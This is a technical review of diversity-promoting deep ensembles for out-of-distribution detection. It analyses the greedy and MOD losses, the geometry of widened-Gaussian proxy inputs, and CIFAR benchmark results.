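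The next step is the marginal gain, the improvement from adding one more function. They choose f(x) = −log x, which gives the KL divergence from q to p, and arrive at the following quantity to minimise:

average over z drawn from Kₖ of [ −log p(z) + log( (1/M) Σⱼ₍ⱼ≤ₖ₎ Kⱼ(z) ) ].

The first part of this expression favours functions that are probable under the posterior, and the second penalises functions close to existing members. The proof discards another part of the marginal gain because a constant bounds it from above. The discarded part can still vary below that bound, so the two problems are not strictly equivalent, but for this choice of f it can change the objective by at most 1 nat.

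This average over functions takes too much computation, so the derivation replaces it with the value at the centre of the new kernel, z = zₖ. By Bayes' theorem, −log p(zₖ) is, up to a constant, the training loss plus a penalty from the prior. If the prior on the weights is Gaussian, this penalty is weight decay. Inserting the exponential kernels then gives the greedy loss.

The replacement changes the loss in one important way. The sum in the marginal gain runs over all k kernels, including the new member's own, but the sum in the final loss runs only over the k − 1 earlier ones. At its own centre the new kernel equals 1 (leaving out a constant factor), so keeping it would give

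log( 1 + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ exp( −(λ/M) · dⱼ² ) ),

which can never fall below zero. The second member could then gain at most log 2, or 0.69, by moving away from the first. Without the 1, the term for the second member is simply −(λ/M) · d₁², and its reward grows without limit.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to real networks, because it assumes that the algorithm can compare the gains of all candidate functions and choose among the best. In practice, training runs gradient descent once from random weights and is not guaranteed to find one of the best functions. The method also estimates the distance between two networks from proxy samples, because computing the norm of a network's function exactly is NP-hard for networks deeper than three layers. The theorem motivates the form of the loss, but Tiulpin and Blaschko write that the exact guarantee is hard to quantify for neural networks and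 that only experiments could settle it.

### What each reward favours

Suppose four members each output a number between 0 and 1 on some proxy input. The outputs {0, 0, 1, 1} have a variance of 0.25, the largest possible, while the evenly spread {0, 1/3, 2/3, 1} have a variance of only 0.14. MOD therefore favours a split into two opposing groups, even though the members within each group give identical outputs on that input. This hardly matters for flagging unfamiliar inputs, since the user reads the same variance. It matters more if the ensemble is supposed to represent the range of plausible functions. Tiulpin and Blaschko reject the sum of squared distances between all pairs of members, which is the variance up to a constant factor, partly because it approximates a distribution with several peaks poorly.

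The log-sum can behave differently, because when the distances are large its value depends mainly on the nearest earlier member. It lies between −(λ/M) · d²min and that number plus log(k − 1), where dmin is the distance to the nearest earlier member. If λ/M is 1 and two earlier members are at squared distances of 1 and 9, the nearer one receives 99.97% of the weight in the gradient, so moving further from the other barely lowers the log-sum.

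At short distances this preference disappears. Let two earlier members output 0 and 1, and let a third choose a point between them. The loss term takes the following values:

| λ/M | Third member at 0 or 1 | Third member at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.31 |

Lower values are better, so at λ/M = 1 the third member scores best when it copies one of the others, as it would under MOD. The midpoint is better only when λ/M exceeds about 2.4. When all the exponents are small, the log-sum is approximately a constant minus λ/M times the average squared distance to the earlier members, so it rewards much the same thing as variance does.

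Which case applies to a classifier depends on whether the distance is between logits (the raw class scores that go into the softmax) or between probabilities. Tiulpin and Blaschko do not say which they use, but they define each network as a map to unbounded real vectors and pass its outputs directly to the loss, which suggests logits.

If the loss term measured disagreement by the squared distance between logits, a network could increase it without changing its predictions. Adding the same number s to all of a network's logits leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But with K classes, two networks whose logits differ only by this shift are a squared distance of K·s² apart. With ten classes and a shift of 3, that distance is 90, while the mutual information between the two members is still zero. The shift doesn't affect the training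 loss either, so accuracy on held-out data could not reveal it.

The published ensembles do not seem to have exploited this loophole freely. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-10, Tiulpin and Blaschko used λ = 3, M = 11 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. If the loss summed squared distances over logits, each plain gradient step at that rate would enlarge the second member's shift by about 5%, and a thousand steps would multiply it by roughly 10²³. Yet the ensemble reached a normal accuracy of 95.66%, so either the distance is between probabilities or some implementation detail limits the shift. In the first case, no squared distance can exceed 2, so with these settings the most distant earlier member still has at least 58% of the nearest one's weight. The log-sum would then act much more like variance than the derivation suggests.

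Two recent methods limit the reward explicitly. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the disagreement term is a penalty for resembling a reference function g, averaged over training inputs with added noise:

exp( −‖fᵢ(x) − g(x)‖² / 2δ² ).

This penalty lies between 0 and 1. It has dropped to 0.01 once the two outputs are 3δ apart, so moving them further apart barely reduces it. The user has to choose δ, which sets how large a difference counts as disagreement.

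*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains a classifier of remote-sensing images with several output heads. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. All heads learn the correct labels of the clean images, while on blurred images the loss rewards the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the heads' predictions. This divergence has the same formula as mutual information, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of heads or classes, whichever is smaller. Adding the same constant to all of a head's logits does not change the divergence.

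*probly* (2026) describes another method, Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles, which uses no proxy inputs. It rewards each member for having weights as large as possible while still performing well on the training data. Large weights magnify a network's outputs, and on unfamiliar inputs no labels constrain those outputs. The growth that MOD has to limit is the source of diversity in this method, and the user cannot directly control where the members will disagree.

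### Setting the weight without OOD data

Both methods choose the weight of the disagreement term without using OOD data, since the test shift is meant to be unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues advise taking the largest weight γ that does not worsen the training objective on held-out in-distribution data. In most of their regression tasks, they compared validation NLL across seven values of γ from 0.01 to 50.

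The scale of γ depends on the units of the target. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, so with γ = 10 the reward for disagreement is at most 2.5 units of NLL per proxy input. In the one-dimensional example, γ = 3 widened the confidence band away from the data but kept it reasonably narrow near the data. With γ = 10 the band was too wide everywhere, though the mean prediction remained accurate. Across the DNA-binding tasks and nine standard regression datasets, raising γ did little harm to in-distribution NLL up to a point, then fairly consistently made it worse.

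The rule sets an upper limit on disagreement but doesn't determine the right amount. If the proxy inputs are so far from the data that the network can treat them separately, validation loss will hardly change and the rule will allow almost any γ. With only 300 validation examples, as in the DNA tasks, a drop in performance would have to be fairly large to be distinguishable from noise, so the same rule could give a smaller γ with a larger validation set. Jain and colleagues note that γ should also shrink as training data accumulate, and should approach zero if the data come to cover the whole input space.

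Tiulpin and Blaschko followed a similar rule. For ensembles of 11, they searched λ from 0.001 to 10 and kept the highest value that did not measurably harm in-distribution performance over five random seeds. They made this comparison on the in-distribution test set, so their finding that the method preserves accuracy partly results from this selection. The chosen values were between 1 and 5. As λ approached 11, the number of members, the models became less accurate and less well calibrated, although VGG16 degraded much more slowly than the other architectures. On handwritten digits, the best value was 0.1 for every ensemble size they tried. On CIFAR, networks with little capacity diverged when λ was high.

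A weight that passes these checks still leaves the absolute size of the disagreement arbitrary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary ensembles. When networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting controls its scale, α. The ensemble's variance differs from that of an exact Bayesian calculation whose prior has standard deviation τ by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. With a disagreement term, γ or λ takes over much of α's role in setting the scale on the proxy inputs. The arbitrary scale matters less for ranking inputs than for NLL, which depends on the actual width of the prediction.

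### Normalisation layers and training time

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance in the current batch. It also keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training. A batch of widened Gaussian noise has very different statistics from a batch of photographs, so mixing the two would leave the network with averages that fit neither.

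Tiulpin and Blaschko therefore freeze the batch normalisation layers before computing the disagreement term, and report that this substantially helped training converge. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, they give corruption of the layers' statistics as the likely reason, and suggest that a more sophisticated source of proxy inputs might work better.

Training 11 members in sequence on one graphics processor took 74% to 89% longer with the greedy method than with an ordinary deep ensemble, depending on the architecture. It takes longer because each new member must process a second batch at every step, although the earlier members' predictions on the proxy inputs can be kept in memory. If the second batch doubled the training time of every member except the first, the total would rise by 10/11, or 91%, which is close to the highest measured increase.

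Losing parallelism can slow training even more. With 11 processors, an ordinary ensemble takes about as long to train as a single network, because its members never interact. The greedy method trains members one after another, so at the measured overhead it would take roughly 19 to 21 times as long. MOD trains them together, but needs every member's prediction on the same proxy inputs at each step. Jain and colleagues expected the larger batches to add little training time, but expected MOD to need more memory. Neither method slows prediction after training.

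### The case against forced diversity

The strongest evidence against rewarding disagreement comes from image classifiers. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four datasets, rewarding or penalising diversity on the training data by one of four measures. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles, but it made 61% of 134 large-network ensembles worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 71.49% without the reward to 71.10% with a moderate reward and 70.16% with a strong one. Penalising diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles at least as good as before.

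Abe and colleagues attribute this to large classifiers being confident and correct on most inputs. If four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's NLL is 0.01. They can disagree only if at least one of them becomes less confident in the right answer. If one member drops to 0.5, the average falls to 0.87 and the NLL rises to 0.14. To avoid raising the NLL this way, a diversity reward would have to increase disagreement only on inputs the ensemble would otherwise misclassify. But Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward increased disagreement most.

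The argument does not hold in regression, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensembles of large regression networks can benefit when the loss rewards diversity.

This cancellation creates a different problem when members train jointly, on a loss that depends only on the ensemble's average prediction. Jeffares and colleagues call it learner collusion. If three members all correctly predict 5, and then one adds 10 to its output while another subtracts 10, the average is still 5 but the variance rises from 0 to about 67. The ensemble has gained no new information, and removing only one of the distorted members would now make the average wrong.

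Jeffares and colleagues studied the loss

average member loss − β · diversity,

where diversity is the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss. At β = 0 the members train independently, and at β = 1 the expression reduces to the ensemble's loss. On four regression datasets, diversity shot up as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each member's constant offset removed about half of it. Leaving out some members at test time also did much more damage near β = 1 than at lower values. On ImageNet, joint training reduced the accuracy of five ResNet-18 networks from 68.1% to 62.7%, and of five SqueezeNets from 56.3% to 42.7%.

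They also prove that for β above 1 the loss has no lower limit if the members' individual losses can grow without limit. Members can then increase their diversity faster than their errors, so training can keep lowering the loss by making their predictions worse.

### Do the objections reach proxy inputs?

Both studies rewarded diversity on inputs with known labels. Proxy inputs drawn from noise have no correct label, so disagreement on them does not replace correct predictions with wrong ones. Abe and colleagues note that the published gains from diversity methods come from small networks or from using other training data. The harm they describe can still arise indirectly, because each network uses the same weights for proxy and training inputs.

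The in-distribution results of Tiulpin and Blaschko are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the chosen λ changed the accuracy of large networks by less than 0.1 percentage points in five of six comparisons and raised it by about 0.5 points in the sixth. On street-view house numbers, where the ordinary ensembles were already more than 99% accurate, performance was slightly worse. The accuracy of the 164-layer networks fell from 99.46% to 99.38%, and their calibration error rose from 0.25% to 0.81%. Confident, correct predictions were most common on this dataset, so the mechanism described by Abe and colleagues should do the most damage there.

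In the greedy experiments, large networks became better at detecting OOD inputs, while a small 20-layer network gained little. Abe and colleagues found the opposite effect of network size, but they measured a different outcome, so the two results do not contradict each other. A large network plausibly has enough spare capacity to fit the labels and disagree elsewhere, whereas a small one has to trade one against the other.

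Jain and colleagues found no harm to in-distribution performance either. On the DNA tasks, the average NLL was −0.427 for an ordinary ensemble, −0.431 for MOD and −0.432 for MOD-in, which rewards variance on the training inputs. But the results provide little evidence about large classifiers, because these were small regression networks, which Abe and colleagues would expect to be unharmed whichever inputs the reward applied to.

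Collusion on the training data is also less of a risk here, because MOD and the greedy method penalise each member for its own errors. If one member adds 10 to its predictions and another subtracts 10, each is still penalised for its full error. In the greedy method, earlier members also can't adjust to offset a new member's errors, because their weights are fixed.

On the proxy inputs, however, no individual error term constrains the members, and they can increase the reward most easily by adding opposite constant offsets to their predictions. Such offsets would be good enough for flagging inputs just like the proxies. But the members may learn to apply an offset only to the proxies, which would leave other unfamiliar inputs unaffected. Jeffares and colleagues found something similar in joint training, where the diversity that lowered the training loss did not generalise to new data. One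 could easily adapt their test by subtracting each member's average offset on the proxy inputs and measuring how much disagreement remains.

Some ordinary ensembles disagree too little. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, a Gaussian process had much more epistemic uncertainty than the ensemble and achieved a better negative log-likelihood on the PEMS dataset. A disagreement term could in principle add some of the missing uncertainty if it acted on the right inputs.

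Abe and colleagues' objection applies again when proxy inputs resemble data the model could classify correctly. A blurred satellite image of a forest still shows a forest, and a scan from a second hospital still has a correct diagnosis. Rewarding disagreement on such inputs lowers confidence in predictions that may be right. Abe and colleagues tested their ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set on which classifiers tend to do worse. The reward for diversity again helped small networks and harmed large ones.

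## How the widened Gaussian is built and where its samples fall

The easiest way to get inputs that have no correct label is to generate noise. Tiulpin and Blaschko fit a Gaussian to each pixel value across the training images, then widen it and draw samples. The method needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each input dimension, so it doesn't require a second dataset.

### Why the method needs a sampling distribution

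The greedy loss depends on how far apart two networks are as functions. The usual measure is

d²(z₁, z₂) = ∫ ‖z₁(x) − z₂(x)‖² p\*(x) dx,

where p\* is a probability density over inputs, here the proxy distribution. Some such density is necessary even with unlimited computing power. Far from the data, the gap between two ReLU networks typically keeps growing, so an unweighted integral over the whole input space would be infinite. A Gaussian p\* falls off fast enough to keep it finite.

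Such an integral is hard to compute exactly. In *Function Norms for Neural Networks*, Rannen-Triki, Berman and colleagues (2019) studied how hard it is to compute the norm of a ReLU network, or its distance from the zero function. Tiulpin and Blaschko cite this work for NP-hardness, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. One way to see why is that a network can encode a logical formula by outputting zero everywhere except near the assignments that make the formula true. The norm is then zero exactly when no such assignment exists, so a fast method for computing norms would also quickly solve satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem.

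The greedy loss therefore replaces the integral with an average over n inputs drawn from p\*. The typical error of this estimate falls as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, but the error of a given estimate has no guaranteed bound. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, point out that values at individual points cannot give tight, guaranteed bounds on a norm without strong assumptions, because a network can have a narrow spike that every sample misses. Their method instead uses the network's internal structure to compute the range of possible outputs over whole boxes of inputs. It then adds up the bounds and subdivides the boxes where they are loosest.

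Gründler and colleagues experiment in at most two dimensions. For norms that include derivatives, they halve a box along every axis, which produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes in d dimensions. The space of 32 × 32 colour images has 3,072 dimensions, so splitting it once this way would produce about 10⁹²⁵ boxes, and anyone training an ensemble of image classifiers has to use samples instead.

A missed spike is probably a minor problem for a disagreement term. The dependence on p\* is a much larger one, because p\* determines which differences count. If two networks give the same outputs on noise but different outputs on every photograph, the distance between them is zero under a p\* made of noise. In the theory behind the greedy loss, distance depends only on the two functions, but in training it also depends on the engineer's choice of proxy inputs.

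### The recipe

The procedure has four steps.

1. For each input dimension j, compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ over the training set.
2. Define a Gaussian with the same means and larger standard deviations, ασⱼ, where the widening factor α is 5. Set the covariance between different dimensions to zero, so that the covariance matrix is diagonal.
3. Draw as many samples as there are training examples.
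4. At each training step, pass a batch of these samples through the network along with a batch of training examples, and compute the disagreement term on the samples.

In the pseudocode of the shorter workshop paper, Tiulpin and Blaschko draw the samples once, before the first member trains, and reuse them for every member. Over 100 passes through the data, each network trains on each noise image about 100 times. A large network could memorise these images and learn to disagree with the other members only on them. That seems unlikely to matter much, because a convolutional network responds in much the same way to any sample of independent noise. Measuring disagreement on fresh samples would be an easy way to check.

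The widening multiplies each dimension's standard deviation by five, so it has no effect on dimensions that never vary. In MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Tiulpin and Blaschko also used, some corner pixels are black in every training image. Their standard deviation is zero, so they are black in every proxy too. An unfamiliar image with a mark on one of those pixels differs from the training data in a way that no proxy does. Adding a small constant to every σⱼ would fix this.

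### Three versions of the variance

The published descriptions differ on how much wider the Gaussian is. The main text of Tiulpin and Blaschko's full paper gives five times the variance, or √5 (about 2.2) times the standard deviation. The main text of the workshop paper gives five times the standard deviation, or 25 times the variance. The appendices of both papers define the Gaussian as N(μ, α · Σ) and set the diagonal entries of Σ to (ασⱼ)². Read literally, this makes the variance α³σⱼ², which is 125 times that of the data when α = 5.

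The second reading is the most plausible because the workshop paper states it in words, and because it matches the entries of Σ if the α in front is a notation error. The geometry below assumes this reading. The variance used in the experiments can't be determined from the text alone, so anyone reproducing them would need to take the value from the released code.

The choice of reading could affect the size of the disagreement term as well as the position of the samples. Because ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, the squared gap between two members grows roughly in proportion to the variance of the proxies. If the disagreement term compares logits, moving from the first reading to the third would multiply the squared gap by up to 25, so a value of λ tuned under one reading would be far too large or too small under another. If the term compares probabilities, the effect is much smaller.

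### DECORATE, an earlier method with artificial data

Training ensembles on invented inputs predates deep ensembles. In 2005 Prem Melville and Raymond Mooney published "Creating diversity in ensembles using artificial data", about the DECORATE algorithm. Tiulpin and Blaschko cite DECORATE as a similar technique that generates in-distribution data.

DECORATE draws artificial examples from a Gaussian fitted to the training data and gives them labels that tend to disagree with the current ensemble's predictions. For example, if the ensemble gives an artificial point a 90% chance of being class A and 10% of being class B, the point would usually be labeled B. Each new member is trained on both the real and artificial examples, which makes it differ from the existing members.

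DECORATE draws artificial points from a Gaussian fitted to the data, without widening it. In two dimensions, about 86% of the samples from a fitted Gaussian fall within two standard deviations of the mean, where most of the data are. Wherever the ensemble is already right, a label that contradicts it is wrong, and the new member has to fit that label alongside the correct labels of nearby points. Abe and colleagues found the same problem when they rewarded diversity on training data. Widening the Gaussian moves most of the artificial points to places where no real label contradicts theirs.

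The greedy method also drops the labels. A contradictory label trains the new member towards a particular class, and once the member predicts that class with near certainty, further training on the label gains little. The greedy term rewards distance from the earlier members' outputs, in any direction. It can therefore be used with any kind of output, including regression, but if the distance is measured between logits, it can keep growing with no natural stopping point.

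### Why the two-moons figure looks good

Tiulpin and Blaschko illustrate their method on two-moons, a toy dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. They generated 300 noisy points and trained ensembles of 11 small networks with hidden layers of 128 units. The ordinary ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and it made a confident prediction even for a point far to one side of both crescents. With the disagreement term, uncertainty increased with distance from the data if λ was high enough.

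In two dimensions the widened Gaussian is well suited to this. If distances are in units of the data's standard deviation along each axis, the share of samples within a distance R of the mean is

1 − exp(−R² / 2α²).

With α = 5 and R = 2, 7.7% of the samples fall within two standard deviations of the centre, and half fall within 5.9. Of 300 proxies, about 23 would land on or near the crescents, and the rest would surround them on all sides. The few that land among the data do little harm, because the widened Gaussian has only 1/25 of the unwidened density at the centre, and the labels easily outweigh these proxies. A few hundred points are enough to cover the part of the plane shown in the figure.

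Most real problems have more than two input dimensions, and the share of proxies close to the mean falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Each dimension adds an average of 1 to the squared distance between a data point and the mean, so a typical data point in d dimensions lies about √d from the mean. The share of proxies within that distance is 3.9% in two dimensions and 0.09% in five. In ten it is about two in a million, so even for a small table with ten columns, almost no proxies fall in the middle of the data.

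### A thin shell in 3,072 dimensions

A proxy's squared distance from the mean is α² times the sum of d squared standard normal variables. The sum averages d, and its fluctuations become small relative to d as d grows. For a 32 × 32 colour image with α = 5, the typical distance is

5 × √3072 ≈ 277,

with a standard deviation of only about 3.5. Roughly 95% of the samples lie between 270 and 284, and the chance that one lands closer than 250 is less than one in a trillion. The samples form a thin shell.

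The training images lie at a root-mean-square distance of about √3072, or 55, from their mean. This figure depends only on the variance of each pixel, so it holds however strongly the pixels are correlated. Individual photographs vary around it much more than noise samples do, because high-contrast pictures lie farther out than low-contrast ones.

Images can't vary enough to reach the proxies because pixel values have limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixel values have a mean of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. No valid value is more than about 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, so no valid image can be farther than about 118 from the mean, measured in standard deviations across all its values. That is less than halfway to the shell where the proxies lie. Images of uniform random noise are at about 64, and images in which every value is randomly 0 or 1 are at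 about 111.

Hafner and colleagues placed their proxies at the edge of the data and relied on uncertainty to spread outward, whereas the widened Gaussian relies on it to spread inward, from a shell at 277 to the region inside 118 where all actual test images lie. The argument from straight lines does not help much here because it applies beyond the outermost bend in a ReLU network, and a network can bend many times between the data and the shell. Because networks are continuous, the disagreement cannot vanish abruptly just inside the shell, but the geometry does not determine how far in it continues.

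Moving the shell inward would not place proxies near photographs of unfamiliar objects, because the proxies also differ from those photographs in direction. In high dimensions, a random noise image is almost at right angles to any given photograph when both are measured from the mean. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of 1/55, or 0.018, and even the best aligned of 45,000 samples would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

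Training data and proxies this far apart are easy to separate. If the training images were Gaussian with independent pixels, the ideal detector from the density-ratio argument would need only the distance from the mean. With equal numbers of training and proxy inputs, it would accept anything closer than about 101, including a photograph of an unknown object at a distance of around 55. A network can use other cues in real photographs, but the easiest ones to learn are no more useful than distance for recognising an unknown object.

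### What the samples look like as images

With five times the standard deviation, about 69% of the pixel values fall outside the valid range, roughly half of them below black and half above full brightness. The network can process these values, but they could never occur in an image file. The chance that all 3,072 values of a sample are valid is around 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁸.

The diagonal covariance has a larger effect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, whereas those in a proxy are independent, so the sample is white noise. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The data then have a variance of 1.95 in the direction where both pixels get brighter together, and 0.05 in the direction where one brightens as the other darkens. The widened Gaussian has a variance of 25 in both directions, so its standard deviation is 3.6 times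 that of the data in the first direction and 22 times in the second.

Over a whole image, the imbalance can become so large that the proxies are no wider than the data in the directions where the data varies most. If 100 directions carried 90% of the variance of the photographs, the average variance along each would be about 28, compared with 25 for the proxies. In the remaining 2,972 directions, which contain mostly fine detail, the proxies would have about 240 times the variance of the data. The proxies are therefore "widened in every input dimension" when each pixel is taken separately, but not along many combinations of pixels.

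The widened Gaussian is narrower than the training data in some directions, such as average brightness. Independent pixel values largely cancel when averaged, so the mean brightness of the proxies has a standard deviation of only 5/√3072, or 0.09 in units of a single pixel's standard deviation. That is about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, so practically every proxy has the same medium brightness. Photographs vary far more, because a night scene is dark in most places at once. A shift toward darker images, which is common when a camera moves to a new site, lies in this direction.

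This also gives a more concrete reason to freeze the batch normalisation layers. Many filters in the first layer of an image classifier respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, the variance of such a filter's output would be 500 times its usual value on the proxies, compared with about 13 times for a filter that adds the two pixels. Averages over a mixed batch would suit neither kind of input, and the distortion would differ between filters.

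The table compares the three published readings with an unwidened Gaussian. The pixel figures use the approximate CIFAR-10 mean and standard deviation given above.

| Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation multiplied by | Share within 2 standard deviations of the data, in 2 dimensions | Typical distance in 3,072 dimensions | Pixel values out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 55 | 5% |
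| 5 | 2.2 | 33% | 124 | 37% |
| 25 | 5 | 8% | 277 | 69% |
| 125 | 11.2 | 1.6% | 620 | 86% |

In two dimensions, the three readings give quite different samplers, and under the mildest, a third of the proxies would fall close to the data. The differences matter less for images, because all three readings produce white noise and put the shell outside the region of valid images, although the first puts it only just outside.

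### Possible repairs

Tiulpin and Blaschko report results for only one widening factor, α = 5, which they say worked well. They tested one alternative to the Gaussian, using real photographs from CIFAR-10 as proxies for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with mixed results. They list their limited exploration of proxy distributions as a weakness of their work. The effects of a smaller α, a full covariance or sampling in feature space on their ensembles therefore have to be inferred from the geometry.

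Lowering α is the easiest change. At α = 1, the shell's radius shrinks to 55, the typical distance of the photographs, and about 95% of the pixel values become valid. But the samples are still white noise. α controls only the contrast of the noise, so no value makes the samples resemble a photograph of an unfamiliar object. As α approaches zero, the samples converge on the average training image, a grey blur.

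A single α also leaves most distances without samples. Drawing a new α for each sample, for example uniformly between 0 and 5, would spread the proxies over all distances up to about 277 with no extra computation. Clipping the values to the valid range would also be easy. It would move the shell in to a distance of about 99 and set most values to the minimum or maximum, so the proxies would look like the black-and-white static in some OOD benchmarks. Good scores on that static would then be weaker evidence that the disagreement generalises.

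Using the full covariance matrix would address the correlations. One factorises the covariance of the data as Σ = LLᵀ and computes each sample as

x = μ + α · Lε,

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This widens the data by the same factor in every direction, including average brightness. The samples would look like soft clouds of colour instead of static. For small photographs it is quite feasible, since the matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images to estimate them from. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, the matrix would have about 11 billion distinct entries, and one would need an approximation.

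Using the full covariance does not bring more values into the valid range. Each pixel keeps the same variance as before, so with α = 5 about 69% of the values would still be out of range, now in connected patches. Combining it with an α of 2 would reduce that to about 32%. Such samples would also be harder to tell from photographs than white noise is, because the network could no longer use the relation between neighbouring pixels and would have to rely on the edges and objects that a Gaussian cannot reproduce. That might make the disagreement carry over better to real images, or it might reduce in-distribution accuracy more, since it would be harder for the members to treat the two kinds of input separately.

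Samples can also be drawn in a learned feature space, where a direction can correspond to a change in shape or texture instead of a change in one pixel. But each independently trained ensemble member learns its own features, so a point in one member's feature space has no counterpart in another's. Either the members would have to share a feature extractor, which would leave only their upper layers free to disagree, or a decoder would have to turn the sampled features back into images. High dimensionality would also still separate the samples from the data. With 512 independent features and α = 5, the data would lie about 23 from the mean and the samples about 113, with almost nothing between them.

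## What the widened Gaussian changed on image benchmarks

Samples from a widened Gaussian look like static and lie far from any real image, so training on them should make an ensemble disagree on static, but it is less clear that the ensemble would also disagree on photographs. Tiulpin and Blaschko appear to have published the only tests, which compared their greedy ensembles with ordinary deep ensembles.

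The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (street-view house numbers), with three architectures for each dataset: PreResNet164, a 164-layer residual network; VGG16BN, an older 16-layer design with batch normalisation; and WideResNet28x10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Every ensemble had 11 members, and each experiment ran with five random seeds. The reported results show how well mutual information, the uncertainty score, separated in-distribution test images from each of ten OOD test sets, averaged over the ten.

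| Training data | PreResNet164 | VGG16BN | WideResNet28x10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| SVHN | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 |

The table gives the ordinary ensemble's average AUC, followed by the greedy ensemble's. The average FPR95 also fell in eight of the nine cases and stayed the same in the ninth. Tiulpin and Blaschko conclude that their method is substantially better on average for every architecture and dataset.

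That is true of the averages, but four of the ten test sets are synthetic. Three consist of uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli noise (where each value takes one of two levels at random), which is much like the proxy inputs. The fourth contains random blobs.

### Synthetic and real test images

Tiulpin and Blaschko do not average the synthetic and real test sets separately, so the averages in this table are calculated from their rounded results for individual sets. CIFAR-100 is the most informative case because the ordinary ensembles had the most room to improve.

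| OOD test set | PreResNet164 | VGG16BN | WideResNet28x10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.51 → 1.00 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| Bernoulli noise | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.94 |
| Blobs | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| Average, synthetic | 0.760 → 0.968 | 0.888 → 0.980 | 0.898 → 0.980 |
| Textures | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.84 → 0.88 |
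| LSUN (scenes) | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.91 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.84 → 0.88 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Average, real | 0.810 → 0.822 | 0.792 → 0.832 | 0.832 → 0.855 |

PreResNet164 had the largest gain in average AUC, but the synthetic image sets account for 92% of that gain, and uniform noise alone for more than half. Its AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.97 on synthetic images but only from 0.81 to 0.82 on real ones. The other two architectures gained more on real images, about 0.04 for VGG16BN and 0.02 for WideResNet28x10, but the synthetic sets still account for 61% and 70% of their improvement.

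On real images, PreResNet164 became worse by the other main measure, FPR95. Its average rose from 0.54 to 0.60, with increases on five of the six real test sets, all except the house numbers. On synthetic images, its average fell from 0.35 to 0.10. The paper's precision figures only make sense if OOD images count as the positives, so FPR95 here should be the share of ordinary CIFAR-100 images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. VGG16BN and WideResNet28x10 improved slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55 and from 0.47 to 0.46.

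AUC can improve while FPR95 worsens because the two metrics weight different parts of the ranking. On textures, PreResNet164's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, but its FPR95 also rose, from 0.64 to 0.78. The greedy ensemble must have ranked many textures higher than the ordinary ensemble did, but ranked the hardest few lower relative to the CIFAR-100 images. Training on the proxies seems to have made its members disagree on some kinds of texture but not others.

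### Which images the ensembles learned to flag

On uniform and Bernoulli noise, the greedy ensembles reached an AUC of 1.00 with every architecture and every training dataset. Whether an ordinary ensemble detected the noise depended largely on its random seed. On uniform noise, for example, ordinary PreResNet164 ensembles averaged 0.51 with a standard error of 0.09 over five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 0.2. The disagreement term removed this dependence on the seed.

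Gaussian noise was harder to detect, even though the proxies are themselves Gaussian noise. The AUC stayed at 0.94 or 0.95 on CIFAR-100, and the FPR95 for WideResNet28x10 was still 0.20. The papers do not give the variance of the test noise. If the noise was weak, the images would be nearly grey and lie well inside the shell of proxies, where the ensemble is not guaranteed to disagree. This could explain the result, but it is a guess.

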